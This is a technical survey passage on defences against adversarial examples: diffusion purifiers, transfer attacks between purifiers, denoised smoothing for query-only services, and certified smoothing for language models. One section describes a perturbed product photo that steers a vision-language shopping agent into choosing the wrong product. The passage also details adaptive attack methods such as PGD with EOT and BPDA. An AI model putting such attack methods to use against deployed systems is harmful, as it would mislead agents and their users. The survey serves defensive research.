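Li and colleagues think DiffPure has the wrong training for its task. An ordinary diffusion model learns from clean pictures with noise added, but a purifier has to denoise attacked ones. Their own purifier, ADBM, starts from the same pretrained model and fine-tunes it to remove the attacker's perturbation δ along with the noise. At timestep t, the picture on the path back to the clean one is

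x̂ₜ = √αₜ (x + δ) + √(1 − αₜ) ε − kₜ δ

The coefficient kₜ is the fraction of the perturbation δ that has been removed at step t. It is 0 at the start of denoising and 1 at the end, where only the clean image x remains. With 100 steps on the usual schedule, about three quarters of δ is gone halfway through denoising. A purifier in use does not know δ, so Li and colleagues chose kₜ so that δ cancels out of the formula for each denoising step.

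On CIFAR-10, ADBM beat DiffPure by an average of 4.4 points under the ADBM paper's strong adaptive attack, with similar clean accuracy. ADBM was also tested against transferred and query-based attacks. The 4.4-point gain is modest compared with the drop of more than 20 points in DiffPure's reported robustness under better evaluations.

The best argument for purifiers is that they don't have to be trained for a particular attack. In Nie and colleagues' tests against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their colours, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept only 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 55.0%. The DiffPure figure relied on the adjoint method and is probably too high, but Li and colleagues also report that ADBM does much better than adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks.

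Other designs change the noise. *Purify++* (2023) proposes a different noise schedule and more control over randomness. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) introduces SSNI, which chooses a noise level for each picture from the diffusion model's response to it. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise. It tests its purifier with PGD and EOT, using 20 draws, and compares it with earlier purifiers under BPDA with EOT. The DiffPure results show that the BPDA comparison is much weaker evidence than the PGD test.

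Dou and colleagues also tested their masked-picture purifier with PGD and EOT, using exact gradients. *TARO* (2026) is one of the few defence papers to use the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the robustness of both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while the paper's new purifier was substantially more robust. Attacks generated against that version of DiffPure also failed to break the new purifier.

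*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes thorough tests more practical by providing exact gradients for purifiers that take many random steps, including some that do not use diffusion. But full gradients still require a lot of computation, so *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) falls back on BPDA with EOT and leaves one rival purifier out of the adaptive test.

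Some work from 2026 still tests purification only against attacks made without the purifier. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, made 2,000 adversarial examples for each of twelve combinations of detector and image generator. It attacked the detector alone and then purified the examples, so a good score would show robustness only to oblivious attacks.

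### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to another

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an operator can stay safe by keeping the choice of purifier secret. They attacked one purifier and tried the resulting images on eight others. The attacker had the weights of the frozen classifier, a ResNet-50, but could not access or query the target purifier.

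The attacker's own purifier was a diffusion model that removes noise in only three steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Wang and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD through it and the classifier, with five random draws per step and a perturbation limit of 4/255. They attacked 500 pictures from the dataset of the 2017 contest that the guided denoiser had won, taking 2.3 minutes per picture.

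The table gives the share of pictures that each system labelled wrongly. In the middle column, PGD targeted the classifier alone.

| Target purifier | No attack | PGD on the bare classifier | PGD through the attacker's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
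| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

An oblivious attack, which ignores the purifier, raised DiffPure's error rate by barely a percentage point, but an attack through a different purifier caused errors on nearly two thirds of the images. Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4%, which includes the classifier with no purifier. The average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%.

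BPDA did poorly here too, fooling DiffPure on only 15.8% of the pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to BPDA's assumption that a purifier returns something close to its input. Simple filters and JPEG compression do, but diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean pictures.

The attacker needs a purifier that resembles the target, and can't rely only on weaknesses in the classifier that all the systems shared. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the averaging filter instead of a diffusion model, the attack fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of the pictures, although the classifier was the same. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the attacker also lacked the classifier's weights.

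The diffusion purifiers also varied little in noise level, with four of the five adding noise up to the same timestep as the attacker's purifier. A defender who chose an unusual noise level might do better, though MimicDiffusion, which starts from a much later timestep, was still wrong 80.8% of the time.

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues changed the colour values of pictures at random and recorded which areas of each purifier's output still changed. These areas overlapped for every pair of purifiers. Choosing a purifier at random for each picture would therefore give limited protection, as it did with MagNet's autoencoders.

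### Purifiers in front of models that read screens

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. As an agent, it can read a web page and decide what to click, so anyone who supplies a picture for that page can try to influence the decision. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put purifiers in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, a public vision-language model, and left its weights unchanged.

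In the main task, the agent sees a rendered shop page with five products and has to choose the one it was asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and tries to make the agent choose that product. The perturbation budget is 64/255, which is large enough to be visible, although human annotators could still recognise the products. Many of the perturbations were made to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to uploaded pictures. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

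The first difficulty was resolution. Existing purifiers shrink a picture to their diffusion model's input size, usually 256 pixels square, which makes small text unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture for the Divide-and-Conquer purifier lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues instead cut each picture into overlapping tiles of the model's input size, purified every tile and joined the results, which reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

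The defences were tested on 60 shop pages, first against an attacker who knew the model but not the defence, and then against an adaptive attack through both the defence and the model. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to areas that attract the model's attention and less elsewhere. The version in the last row adds more noise to the other areas as well.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
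|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Most of the protection from JPEG compression depended on the attacker not expecting it. The diffusion purifiers did much better under both attacks and reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. The two versions of Divide-and-Conquer were less than two points apart in the oblivious test, but 23 points apart when the attacker took the purifier into account.

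The adaptive results for the diffusion purifiers are upper bounds on robustness, as Lin and colleagues say. The attack took 60 steps with two random draws per step, far fewer than the 200 steps and 20 draws that Li and colleagues used on DiffPure. When Lin and colleagues continued the attack to 180 steps and added a restart, on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points with a single noise level and by 2.5 points with Divide-and-Conquer. Their check for gradient masking used only ten pages, and accuracy hardly changed between budgets of 8/255 and 24/255. A strong attack should gain from a budget three times as large, so the 80.8% in particular should be tested with a longer attack before anyone relies on it.

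SSNI uses each image to estimate how much noise to add, but this did not help. It kept 56.7% accuracy against the unaware attacker, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. Smooth perturbations raised SSNI's noise estimate by only about 1%, apparently because they look like ordinary image content. This may also be why SSNI did so badly in Wang and colleagues' transfer tests. Removing the attention map from Divide-and-Conquer made no clear difference to clean or robust accuracy.

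Purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. The agent's decision depends on these photos, which are also what the attacker alters.

Lin and colleagues reduced Divide-and-Conquer from 200 denoising steps to four with almost no loss of robustness to the unaware attacker. This cut the time to purify one copy of a shop page from 46 seconds to about one. But the agent needs several copies to make a stable decision. For the questions about text, keeping the loss to 4.0 points required a vote over 20 copies at 1.4 seconds each, or about 28 seconds per photograph if the copies are processed one after another.

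## One denoiser for many classifiers, including services reached only by queries

A front end that works with many classifiers can be trained once and reused for all of them. It may even work with a commercial service that can be reached only through queries. A diffusion model is trained without a classifier, so it can be used with any. Most other front ends are trained with a particular frozen classifier as a guide and may be less effective with another. In experiments so far, denoisers that only remove random noise have transferred fairly well to other classifiers, while front ends that have to resist an attacker have transferred much less well.

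### Moving a front end to a classifier it has not seen

Liao and colleagues trained a logit-guided denoiser with Inception v3, then put it in front of a ResNet. On images attacked at 16/255 using Inception v4, the ResNet scored 48.6% without a defence, 72.7% with this denoiser and 74.6% with one trained using the ResNet itself. The denoiser trained with Inception v3 lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The attacker ignored the denoiser in all these tests, so they show only that its correction of ready-made perturbations carried over to the ResNet. HGD had no robustness to an adaptive attacker, even with the classifier used to train it.

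Vaishnavi and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained autoencoders against attacks on the whole pipeline, then replaced the guide with a classifier of a different design, a simple network with only fully connected layers. They ran PGD through the new pipeline, with 100 steps from each of 50 random starting points and a budget of 0.3 for MNIST digits and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Defence of the new classifier | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
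|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end, classification loss only | 28.8% | 11.9% | 33.6% | 22.5% |
| Front end, reconstruction loss only | 98.2% | 82.2% | 88.4% | 28.7% |
| Front end, both losses | 98.1% | 85.3% | 74.4% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial training, no front end | 93.3% | 71.8% | 79.1% | 61.3% |

The front end trained on the classification loss alone had kept 90.4% of MNIST digits correctly classified under attack when used with its guide, but with the new classifier, accuracy collapsed even on clean digits. This front end had in effect learned to turn digits into patterns that its guide could classify but people and the new classifier could not. The reconstruction loss forces the output to look like a digit, which any digit classifier can recognise. When reused with the new classifier, the front end trained on both losses beat adversarial training of that classifier on MNIST but was more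 than 11 points worse on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the method gave unseen classifiers no useful robustness.

Norouzzadeh and colleagues also trained with both aims. They report that their front ends transfer "to some degree" between classifiers, including some with different designs, and take this as a sign that the front ends remove adversarial content from the image.

Cann, Colbert and Amer (*Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*, 2022) had more success on CIFAR-10. Their front end is a U-net modelled on HGD's, with a similar logit-matching loss, but they train it on PGD attacks through the whole pipeline. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, which also attacks the whole pipeline, averaged over five training runs.

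| Classifier | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guide, a ResNet-18 | 75.9% | 69.4% | 49.9% |
| Another ResNet-18, trained from a different random start | 58.9% | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.5% | 39.7% | 27.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, no front end | 84.1% | 76.3% | 49.1% |

About three quarters of the robust accuracy at 8/255 remained when the denoiser was moved to another ResNet-18, and a little over half remained when it was moved to MobileNetV2. The loss of clean accuracy is the greater obstacle in practice. An undefended ResNet-18 labels 94.8% of clean pictures correctly, and the denoiser would lower that by about 36 points on the second ResNet-18, which few services could accept.

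The size of the guide also mattered. A front end guided by a ResNet-50 gave 38.5% robust accuracy on a ResNet-18, while one guided by a ResNet-18 gave only 28.0% on a ResNet-50. Robustness transferred even less well between datasets. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 as the guide, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept 88.4% clean accuracy but had only 5.8% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Cann and colleagues checked for gradient masking by raising the perturbation budget. Accuracy with the guide fell below 10% at 32/255, as it should if gradients are not masked. Running the attack with 100 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy only slightly. They did not report results for a query attack such as Square, which would have been a useful further check because PGD had overestimated the robustness of classifiers with DnCNN front ends.

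### Why several guides work better than one

Cann and colleagues explain what transfers by distinguishing two kinds of weakness. "Features" are patterns that help to tell the classes apart but that a small perturbation can reverse. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to rely on the same features, which is why adversarial examples transfer between them. "Bugs" are quirks of a single network. A front end trained with one guide learns to compensate for both, but its corrections for the guide's bugs do not help another classifier and may harm it.

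If this is right, training with several guides should help, because they share features but have different bugs. Cann and colleagues therefore looked for perturbations that raise the average loss over all the guides:

max_δ (1/N) Σᵢ L( fᵢ(D(x + δ)), y )

They used up to six guides from a pool of two ResNet-18s, two MobileNetV2s and two SqueezeNets, and tested each front end with a VGG-16, which was not in the pool. Clean accuracy rose steadily with each added guide, while robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off at about three guides. They attribute the levelling off to flaws specific to the VGG-16, which an attacker with full access can still exploit and which adding other guides cannot reveal.

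This limit applies to any front end trained against attacks, because a new classifier has some weaknesses of its own that were not covered in the front end's training. Gaussian noise, by contrast, does not depend on the classifier.

### Surrogates for denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues used this advantage to protect classifiers whose gradients they could not compute. Their stability loss needs gradients from a classifier, so they trained the denoiser with a public classifier as a surrogate for the hidden one. They then certified the pipeline using the hidden classifier's votes. A poorly chosen surrogate lowers the certified radius but does not invalidate the certificate.

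The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ2 radius | ImageNet, gradients available | ImageNet, surrogate | CIFAR-10, gradients available | CIFAR-10, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 48 | 56 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 31 | 41 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 19 | 28 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 12 | 19 | 13 |

On ImageNet, a defender without gradients loses at most two points at these radii. On CIFAR-10, the drop is 11 points at radius 0.25 and 21 at 0.5. Part of the difference probably comes from training. Every ImageNet denoiser was first trained to restore images, while the best CIFAR-10 denoisers for a defender with gradients were trained on the stability loss alone. These fit their classifier more closely, so their performance drops more when the classifier changes.

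The ImageNet test was also fairly easy, because the surrogate for the hidden ResNet-50 was a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, a smaller network from the same family trained on the same images. A customer of a commercial service knows neither the network's design nor its training data.

### Fourteen surrogates or one

Salman and colleagues found, but did not explain, that the number of surrogates a denoiser needed depended on the training method. A CIFAR-10 denoiser trained from scratch on the stability loss needed all 14 surrogates to work well with the hidden ResNet-110, especially at high noise levels. When they trained it first on the mean squared error and then on the stability loss, a single surrogate, a Wide-ResNet, did about as well as 14.

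A denoiser trained with one surrogate may learn a private code, as the digit front ends did. The stability loss does not require the output to resemble the picture, so over 600 passes through the data, the denoiser has ample opportunity to develop patterns that work only for that surrogate. With 14 surrogates of different designs, a pattern has to work for all of them, which makes it more likely to work for a classifier not used in training.

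A denoiser trained on mean squared error already produces something close to the original photograph, which any classifier can use. The stability training that follows lasts only 20 passes at a low learning rate, so it adapts the output to the surrogate without moving it far from the photograph. Vaishnavi and colleagues saw a similar effect from the reconstruction loss on MNIST. So a defender can make the output work with many classifiers either by training with many of them or by keeping the output close to the original image, and the second method takes less computation. Salman and colleagues used just one surrogate on ImageNet to save computation.

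### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues then tried denoised smoothing on the image-labelling services of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Clarifai, without access to the underlying models. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and they counted the highest-scoring label as its answer. When AWS gave several labels the same top score, they took the one listed first.

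The tests on four services used 100 random images from ImageNet's validation set, with 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. They compared three systems for each service: no denoiser, a DnCNN trained on mean squared error, and a DnCNN that had also had stability training with a ResNet as the surrogate. Both denoisers gave higher certified accuracy than no denoiser on all four services, and the stability-trained one was generally the best. ResNets trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes were therefore useful surrogates for services with unknown designs and their own label sets.

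The evidence is limited, however. With 100 pictures, a certified accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Salman and colleagues also tried three surrogates for each service and reported whichever did best on those same pictures, which slightly favours stability training.

The services' labels cause a difficulty that ImageNet classifiers don't have. If a service returns "dog" for some noisy copies and "puppy" for others, the vote splits and the certified radius shrinks, even though the service has recognised the animal every time. If it returns "animal" for every copy, the radius is as large as the number of copies allows, but the certified label gives little information. Certified accuracies for two services are therefore hard to compare unless their labels are equally specific.

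A provider can also replace its model without telling its customers. A picture's certificate applies only to the model whose votes produced it, so a customer would have to measure certified accuracy again after an update.

### What 100 votes can certify, and what they cost

The small number of copies limits the radius severely. In the best case, all 100 copies receive the same label. With the usual failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound on that label's true share of the vote is

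p = 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 0.933

and the certified radius is

R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.933) ≈ 0.25 × 1.50 ≈ 0.375

This test uses 100 copies of each picture, which limits the certified radius to less than 0.5, however good the denoiser and the service are. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 takes at least 301 copies, all with the same label. Certified accuracy at that radius is therefore zero, compared with 31% and 33% in the ImageNet results above. A radius of 0.25 requires at least 95 of the 100 copies to receive the same label, and any certificate requires at least 66.

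Salman and colleagues stopped at 100 copies because of their budget. With 1,000 copies per picture, Azure's certified accuracy rose, as the formula predicts. With more copies, the bill rises much faster than the radius. The table assumes a price of $1 per 1,000 pictures sent, a round figure chosen to simplify the arithmetic, and the bill is proportional to that price.

| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius at σ = 0.25 | Bill for one picture |
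|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | $1 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | $10 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | $100 |

The standard certification procedure uses another 100 copies to choose the candidate label, which adds ten cents. Measuring certified accuracy on 500 test pictures with 10,000 copies each would cost about $5,000. In everyday use, a smoothed prediction without a certificate still needs perhaps 100 copies, so it costs 100 times as much as an ordinary prediction.

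Costs are lower for a provider that offers a robust version of its own model, because it pays for computation instead of its own list price. It could also train the denoiser with the real model's gradients, so it would not need a surrogate.

### Learning from queries alone

A surrogate requires some idea of what the hidden classifier does. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, argue that the defender may lack this knowledge, for example when someone without medical training has to protect a medical system. They train the denoiser with the hidden classifier itself, using only its outputs in response to queries.

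To train a denoiser D, one needs to know how the loss would change if each value of the denoised picture z = D(x + η) changed slightly. With the classifier's weights, a single backward pass gives all these slopes. Without them, one can send z, send it again with a small change, and compare the losses. Zhang and colleagues draw q random directions u₁, …, u_q of length 1 and estimate the gradient as

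ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ (d/μ) [ ℓ(z + μuᵢ) − ℓ(z) ] uᵢ

where d is the number of values in z and μ is a small step, 0.005 in their experiments. The service has to return confidence scores for this to work. If it returns only a label, so small a step will usually leave the answer unchanged, and the estimated slope will be zero.

The estimate gets worse as pictures get larger. For a small μ, each term is close to d(uᵢ·g)uᵢ, where g is the true gradient. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to g, so each comparison reveals very little about it. The factor d makes up for this on average, but it also magnifies the part of uᵢ that has nothing to do with g. Working out the average squared error gives

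E‖ĝ − g‖² ≈ ((d − 1)/q) ‖g‖²

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with 192 directions, the squared error of the gradient estimate is 16 times the squared length of the true gradient. The error is therefore typically four times as long as the gradient. A denoiser trained on these estimates reached 5.06% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 30.22% for the same denoiser trained with true gradients.

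Changing the values one at a time instead gives an almost exact slope for each, but it takes one comparison per value, which means 3,072 comparisons for every training picture at every step.

### Shrinking the problem with an autoencoder

To estimate a smaller gradient, Zhang and colleagues put an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses the denoised picture into a code of 192 numbers, and its decoder expands the code back into a picture. After a first round of training on reconstruction, they freeze the decoder and treat it as part of the hidden classifier, so the gradient they estimate by queries has 192 values instead of 3,072. They have all the weights of the encoder and the denoiser, so they can use ordinary backpropagation through both.

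The code is short enough that changing one number at a time is practical. This takes 193 queries per picture, one for the unchanged code and one for each changed number. The method is called ZO-AE-DS, for zeroth-order autoencoder-based denoised smoothing. "Zeroth-order" means it uses function values but no derivatives. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, in per cent.

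| Gradient used in training | Autoencoder | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | no | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
| True gradient | yes | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| 192 random directions | no | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| 20 random directions | yes | 42.72 | 29.57 | 17.85 | 8.52 |
| 192 random directions | yes | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
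| 192 numbers, one at a time | yes | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |

At radius 0.25 (64/255), the autoencoder and the better gradient estimate together raise certified accuracy from 19.16% to 54.87%. The error formula is consistent with these results. With the autoencoder and only 20 random directions, the typical error is about three times the length of the gradient. This setup has slightly less error than 192 directions without the autoencoder, and its certified accuracy is higher at every radius. With the autoencoder, estimating the gradient instead of computing it exactly lowers certified accuracy by only about four percentage points at radius 0.25 and three at 0.5.

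The autoencoder reduces the number of queries and also adds about seven points at radius 0.25 when true gradients are available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it smooths the classifier further. The trained encoder also gives the front end more capacity.

In the table, ZO-AE-DS, which is trained by queries, scores higher than a denoiser trained with true gradients and no autoencoder, but that baseline is weaker than the original results. With gradients, Salman and colleagues reported 56% at radius 0.25 and 41% at 0.5, figures that are higher partly because they chose the best noise level and settings for each radius. ZO-AE-DS is about one point below them at 0.25 and more than five below at 0.5, but well above the 45% and 20% they reported with surrogates.

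### The query bill for training

ZO-AE-DS makes 600 passes through the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so training takes about

600 × 50,000 × 193 ≈ 5.8 billion queries

At the assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries, training would cost $5.8 million before the defended classifier made any predictions. Zhang and colleagues ran the hidden classifier on their own graphics card, where each training pass took about 29 minutes instead of one minute. At that speed, training takes 12 days instead of ten hours.

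Shortening the code from 192 numbers to 96 might halve the number of queries with little loss of accuracy. With true gradients, the shorter code did only about one point worse at radius 0.25. Starting from a denoiser already trained on the mean squared error would allow fewer passes, but it lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 54.87% to 42.61%. Zhang and colleagues think such a denoiser gets stuck in a poor local optimum.

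The method therefore suits an owner who wants to keep a model's weights private but lets a partner query it freely. Someone who pays for each image queried would do better to train the denoiser on surrogate models, which requires no queries to the service.

### Larger pictures

Larger pictures need longer codes, stronger compression or both. On Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compressed each picture's 150,528 colour values into 1,152 numbers. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 68.9% with true gradients and no autoencoder. Adding the autoencoder lowered it to 53.6%, and replacing the true gradients with queries lowered it further to 43.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 63.6%. One pass through the 38,472 training pictures takes about 44 million queries. Zhang and colleagues did not have the computing resources to try the full ImageNet, where Salman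 and colleagues had lost only two points by using surrogates.

Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, attribute the loss of detail to the denoiser and the autoencoder's narrow code. They replace DnCNN with a U-net similar to HGD's to preserve more detail. On CIFAR-10, the U-net followed by an autoencoder certified 61.3% at radius 0.25 and 42.9% at 0.5, about the same as the 61.2% and 43.2% they report for a classifier trained on noisy pictures. On STL-10, whose pictures are 96 pixels square, they report 47.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 26.1% for ZO-AE-DS.

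The improvement on CIFAR-10 is a little smaller than Verma and colleagues suggest, because they list 53.5% and 33.2% for ZO-AE-DS, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 54.9% and 35.5%. The U-net also seems to contribute little to the improvement in the version with an autoencoder. When that version was trained on the classification loss alone, it scored 54.9% and 36.0%, almost the same as the original ZO-AE-DS results. Most of the gain came from an additional loss that pulls the classifier's features for denoised pictures towards its features for clean ones. If these are internal features instead of output scores, a commercial service would not supply them.

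Their result without an autoencoder is harder to explain. With 192 random directions, the U-net certified 58.9% at radius 0.25, three times as much as DnCNN. Verma and colleagues attribute this to a less variable gradient estimate, with about a third of the variance they measured for DnCNN. But the estimate's error relative to the gradient's size depends only on the number of colour values and directions, which the U-net doesn't change. The lower variance could just mean that the gradients were smaller. The additional losses may explain part of the result, and the experiment would be worth repeating with DnCNN trained on the same losses.

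Since 2022, defenders have often been able to avoid training. Carlini and colleagues put a public diffusion model in front of a frozen Wide-ResNet and certified 55.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 42.9% for the best query-trained system. Their method needed no queries until certification. When Verma and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser in query-based training, it did worse than the U-net. They suggest that its repeated addition of noise makes the training unstable. Query-based training is therefore most useful for kinds of picture that no public diffusion model covers well, which may include some medical scans.

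### One front end as a shared target

Attackers have more reason to study a denoiser that many services use. They may not need access to a service to attack it, because attacks developed on their own similar pipeline may transfer, as they did between MagNet's autoencoders and between diffusion purifiers.

A shared denoiser could also make attacks transfer better between services. Vaishnavi and colleagues' three classifiers behaved almost alike behind the same U-net, probably because the U-net did most of the robust classification. If so, a perturbation that misleads the U-net would probably mislead all three. Training with many guides may increase this risk, because it favours outputs that every classifier labels the same way. If Cann and colleagues are right, the weaknesses that remain in such outputs would mostly be features the classifiers share, which let attacks transfer.

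The experiments described here attacked each pipeline separately and did not measure this effect. A direct test would compute perturbations through the shared denoiser and one classifier, then try them on the same denoiser with another classifier. Repeating the test with a separately trained denoiser for each classifier would show how much of the transfer comes from sharing the denoiser.

Denoised smoothing limits the damage from attacks transferred from other services, because its certificates cover those attacks too. Sharing a denoiser also helps defenders, since an improved version can replace the old one everywhere without changes to any classifier. Each service would still have to repeat its certification, because the certified radii depend on its classifier's predictions on the new denoiser's output.

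## Language models that clean their own input

A large language model returns text, so it can repair a damaged sentence before classifying it, whereas an image classifier returns only labels and needs a separate denoiser. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfDenoise, a version of denoised smoothing for text that uses this ability. The frozen model is its own denoiser, so the method needs neither training nor access to the weights. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to harmful requests.

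### Words instead of colour values

Words have no numerical scale as colour values do, so researchers usually measure changes to text by counting them. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ. A budget of two lets an attacker replace any two words with any others, including misspellings. Zhang and colleagues state the budget as a percentage, so a 5% budget allows two replacements in a 40-word news item.

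Gaussian noise, used for pictures, has no direct equivalent for words, so the defender hides words at random instead. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced this form of smoothing as RanMASK. It replaces a fixed share of the words with a marker for a missing word, classifies many such copies and takes a majority vote. A word planted by an attacker can affect only the copies in which it stays visible. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) had earlier proposed swapping words for random synonyms. The guarantee for that method covers only synonyms that the defender knows in advance, while masking covers any replacement.

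RanMASK trains its classifier on masked text. With 90% of the words hidden, the classifier still labelled 91.1% of items correctly on AG News, a set of news summaries on four topics. Training failed at that masking rate on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, because the sentiment may depend on a single word such as "love". SelfDenoise is meant for customers who only rent a language model and so can't retrain it.

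### Mask, repair, classify, vote

SelfDenoise handles a text in four steps.

1. Mask a fixed percentage of the words, m, at random positions.
2. Repair the copy. At mask rates up to 60%, ask the model to fill each gap with a suitable word. At 70% and above, delete the markers and close up the text.
3. Ask the same model to classify the repaired copy.
4. Repeat with new random positions and return the most frequent label.

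In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(D(M(x, s))) = c )

where s is the random set of masked positions, M hides the words at those positions, and D is the repair step. When D fills gaps, it is the language model f with a different prompt. For film reviews, the prompt asks for a natural sentence of the same length, then shows two sentences with gaps and their completed versions.

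Filling works well when few words are missing, because the rest of the sentence usually determines what kind of word belongs in each gap. The model then classifies a complete sentence, which it does better than classifying one with gaps. If eight words in ten are missing, only "the", "film" and "plot" might remain, and the model has to generate the rest of the review. This may turn praise into criticism, much as diffusion models can draw the wrong object when a picture is very noisy. Deleting the markers instead leaves a fragment, but every word in it comes from the input.

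### How many replacements the vote tolerates

Suppose a text has h words, k of them stay visible in each copy, and the attacker replaces d. A copy shows at least one replaced word with probability

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Copies that hide all d replacements are the same for the original and the attacked text. The correct label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most Δ. If p is a lower confidence bound on that share for the original text, the label is safe when

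p − Δ > 0.5

In a 20-word review with 80% of the words masked, four words stay visible. If an attacker replaces two words, the chance that a randomly masked copy shows at least one of them is Δ = 1 − 3,060/4,845, or about 0.368. If the model labels 460 of 500 masked copies "positive", the true share of positive labels is at least 0.897 with 95% confidence. Subtracting Δ leaves 0.529, which is more than half, so no replacement of two words can change the label. For three replacements Δ is 0.51, so even a unanimous vote would leave less than half and could not certify the text.

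This condition rules out the low mask rates at which SelfDenoise fills in words. A replaced word stays visible in a share 1 − m of the copies, so certifying even one replacement takes a mask rate above 50%. The rates that Zhang and colleagues selected fit this limit. On SST-2, the best rate was 20% or 30% for budgets of 1% to 4% of the words, and at least 70% for larger budgets. A typical SST-2 sentence has about 19 words, so a 4% budget does not allow one replacement. On AG News, with about 38 words per item, the change to high mask rates came between budgets of 2% and 3%, which is also where the first replacement becomes possible. In the reported certificates that cover at least one replacement, SelfDenoise therefore only deletes the mask markers and does not use the language model to denoise.

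Zeng and colleagues use a looser condition, p − βΔ > 0.5, where β is the share of correct labels among copies of the original text that show at least one of the positions the attacker will change. Setting β to 1 is always safe. They used p instead because their estimates of β for randomly chosen positions were close to p, but an attacker chooses the positions that matter most, for which β may be higher.

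A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a 20-word review has 12 words masked, and the classifier is always right on copies that show "love" and right on 80% of the others. Then p is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, and with β = p the formula gives 0.53 and certifies one replacement. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes the classifier label every copy showing it negative, the share of correct labels drops to 0.48 and the overall label changes. With β = 1 the formula gives 0.48 and does not certify the replacement. SelfDenoise follows Zeng and colleagues' procedure, so its certified figures have the same weakness unless they were computed with β = 1.

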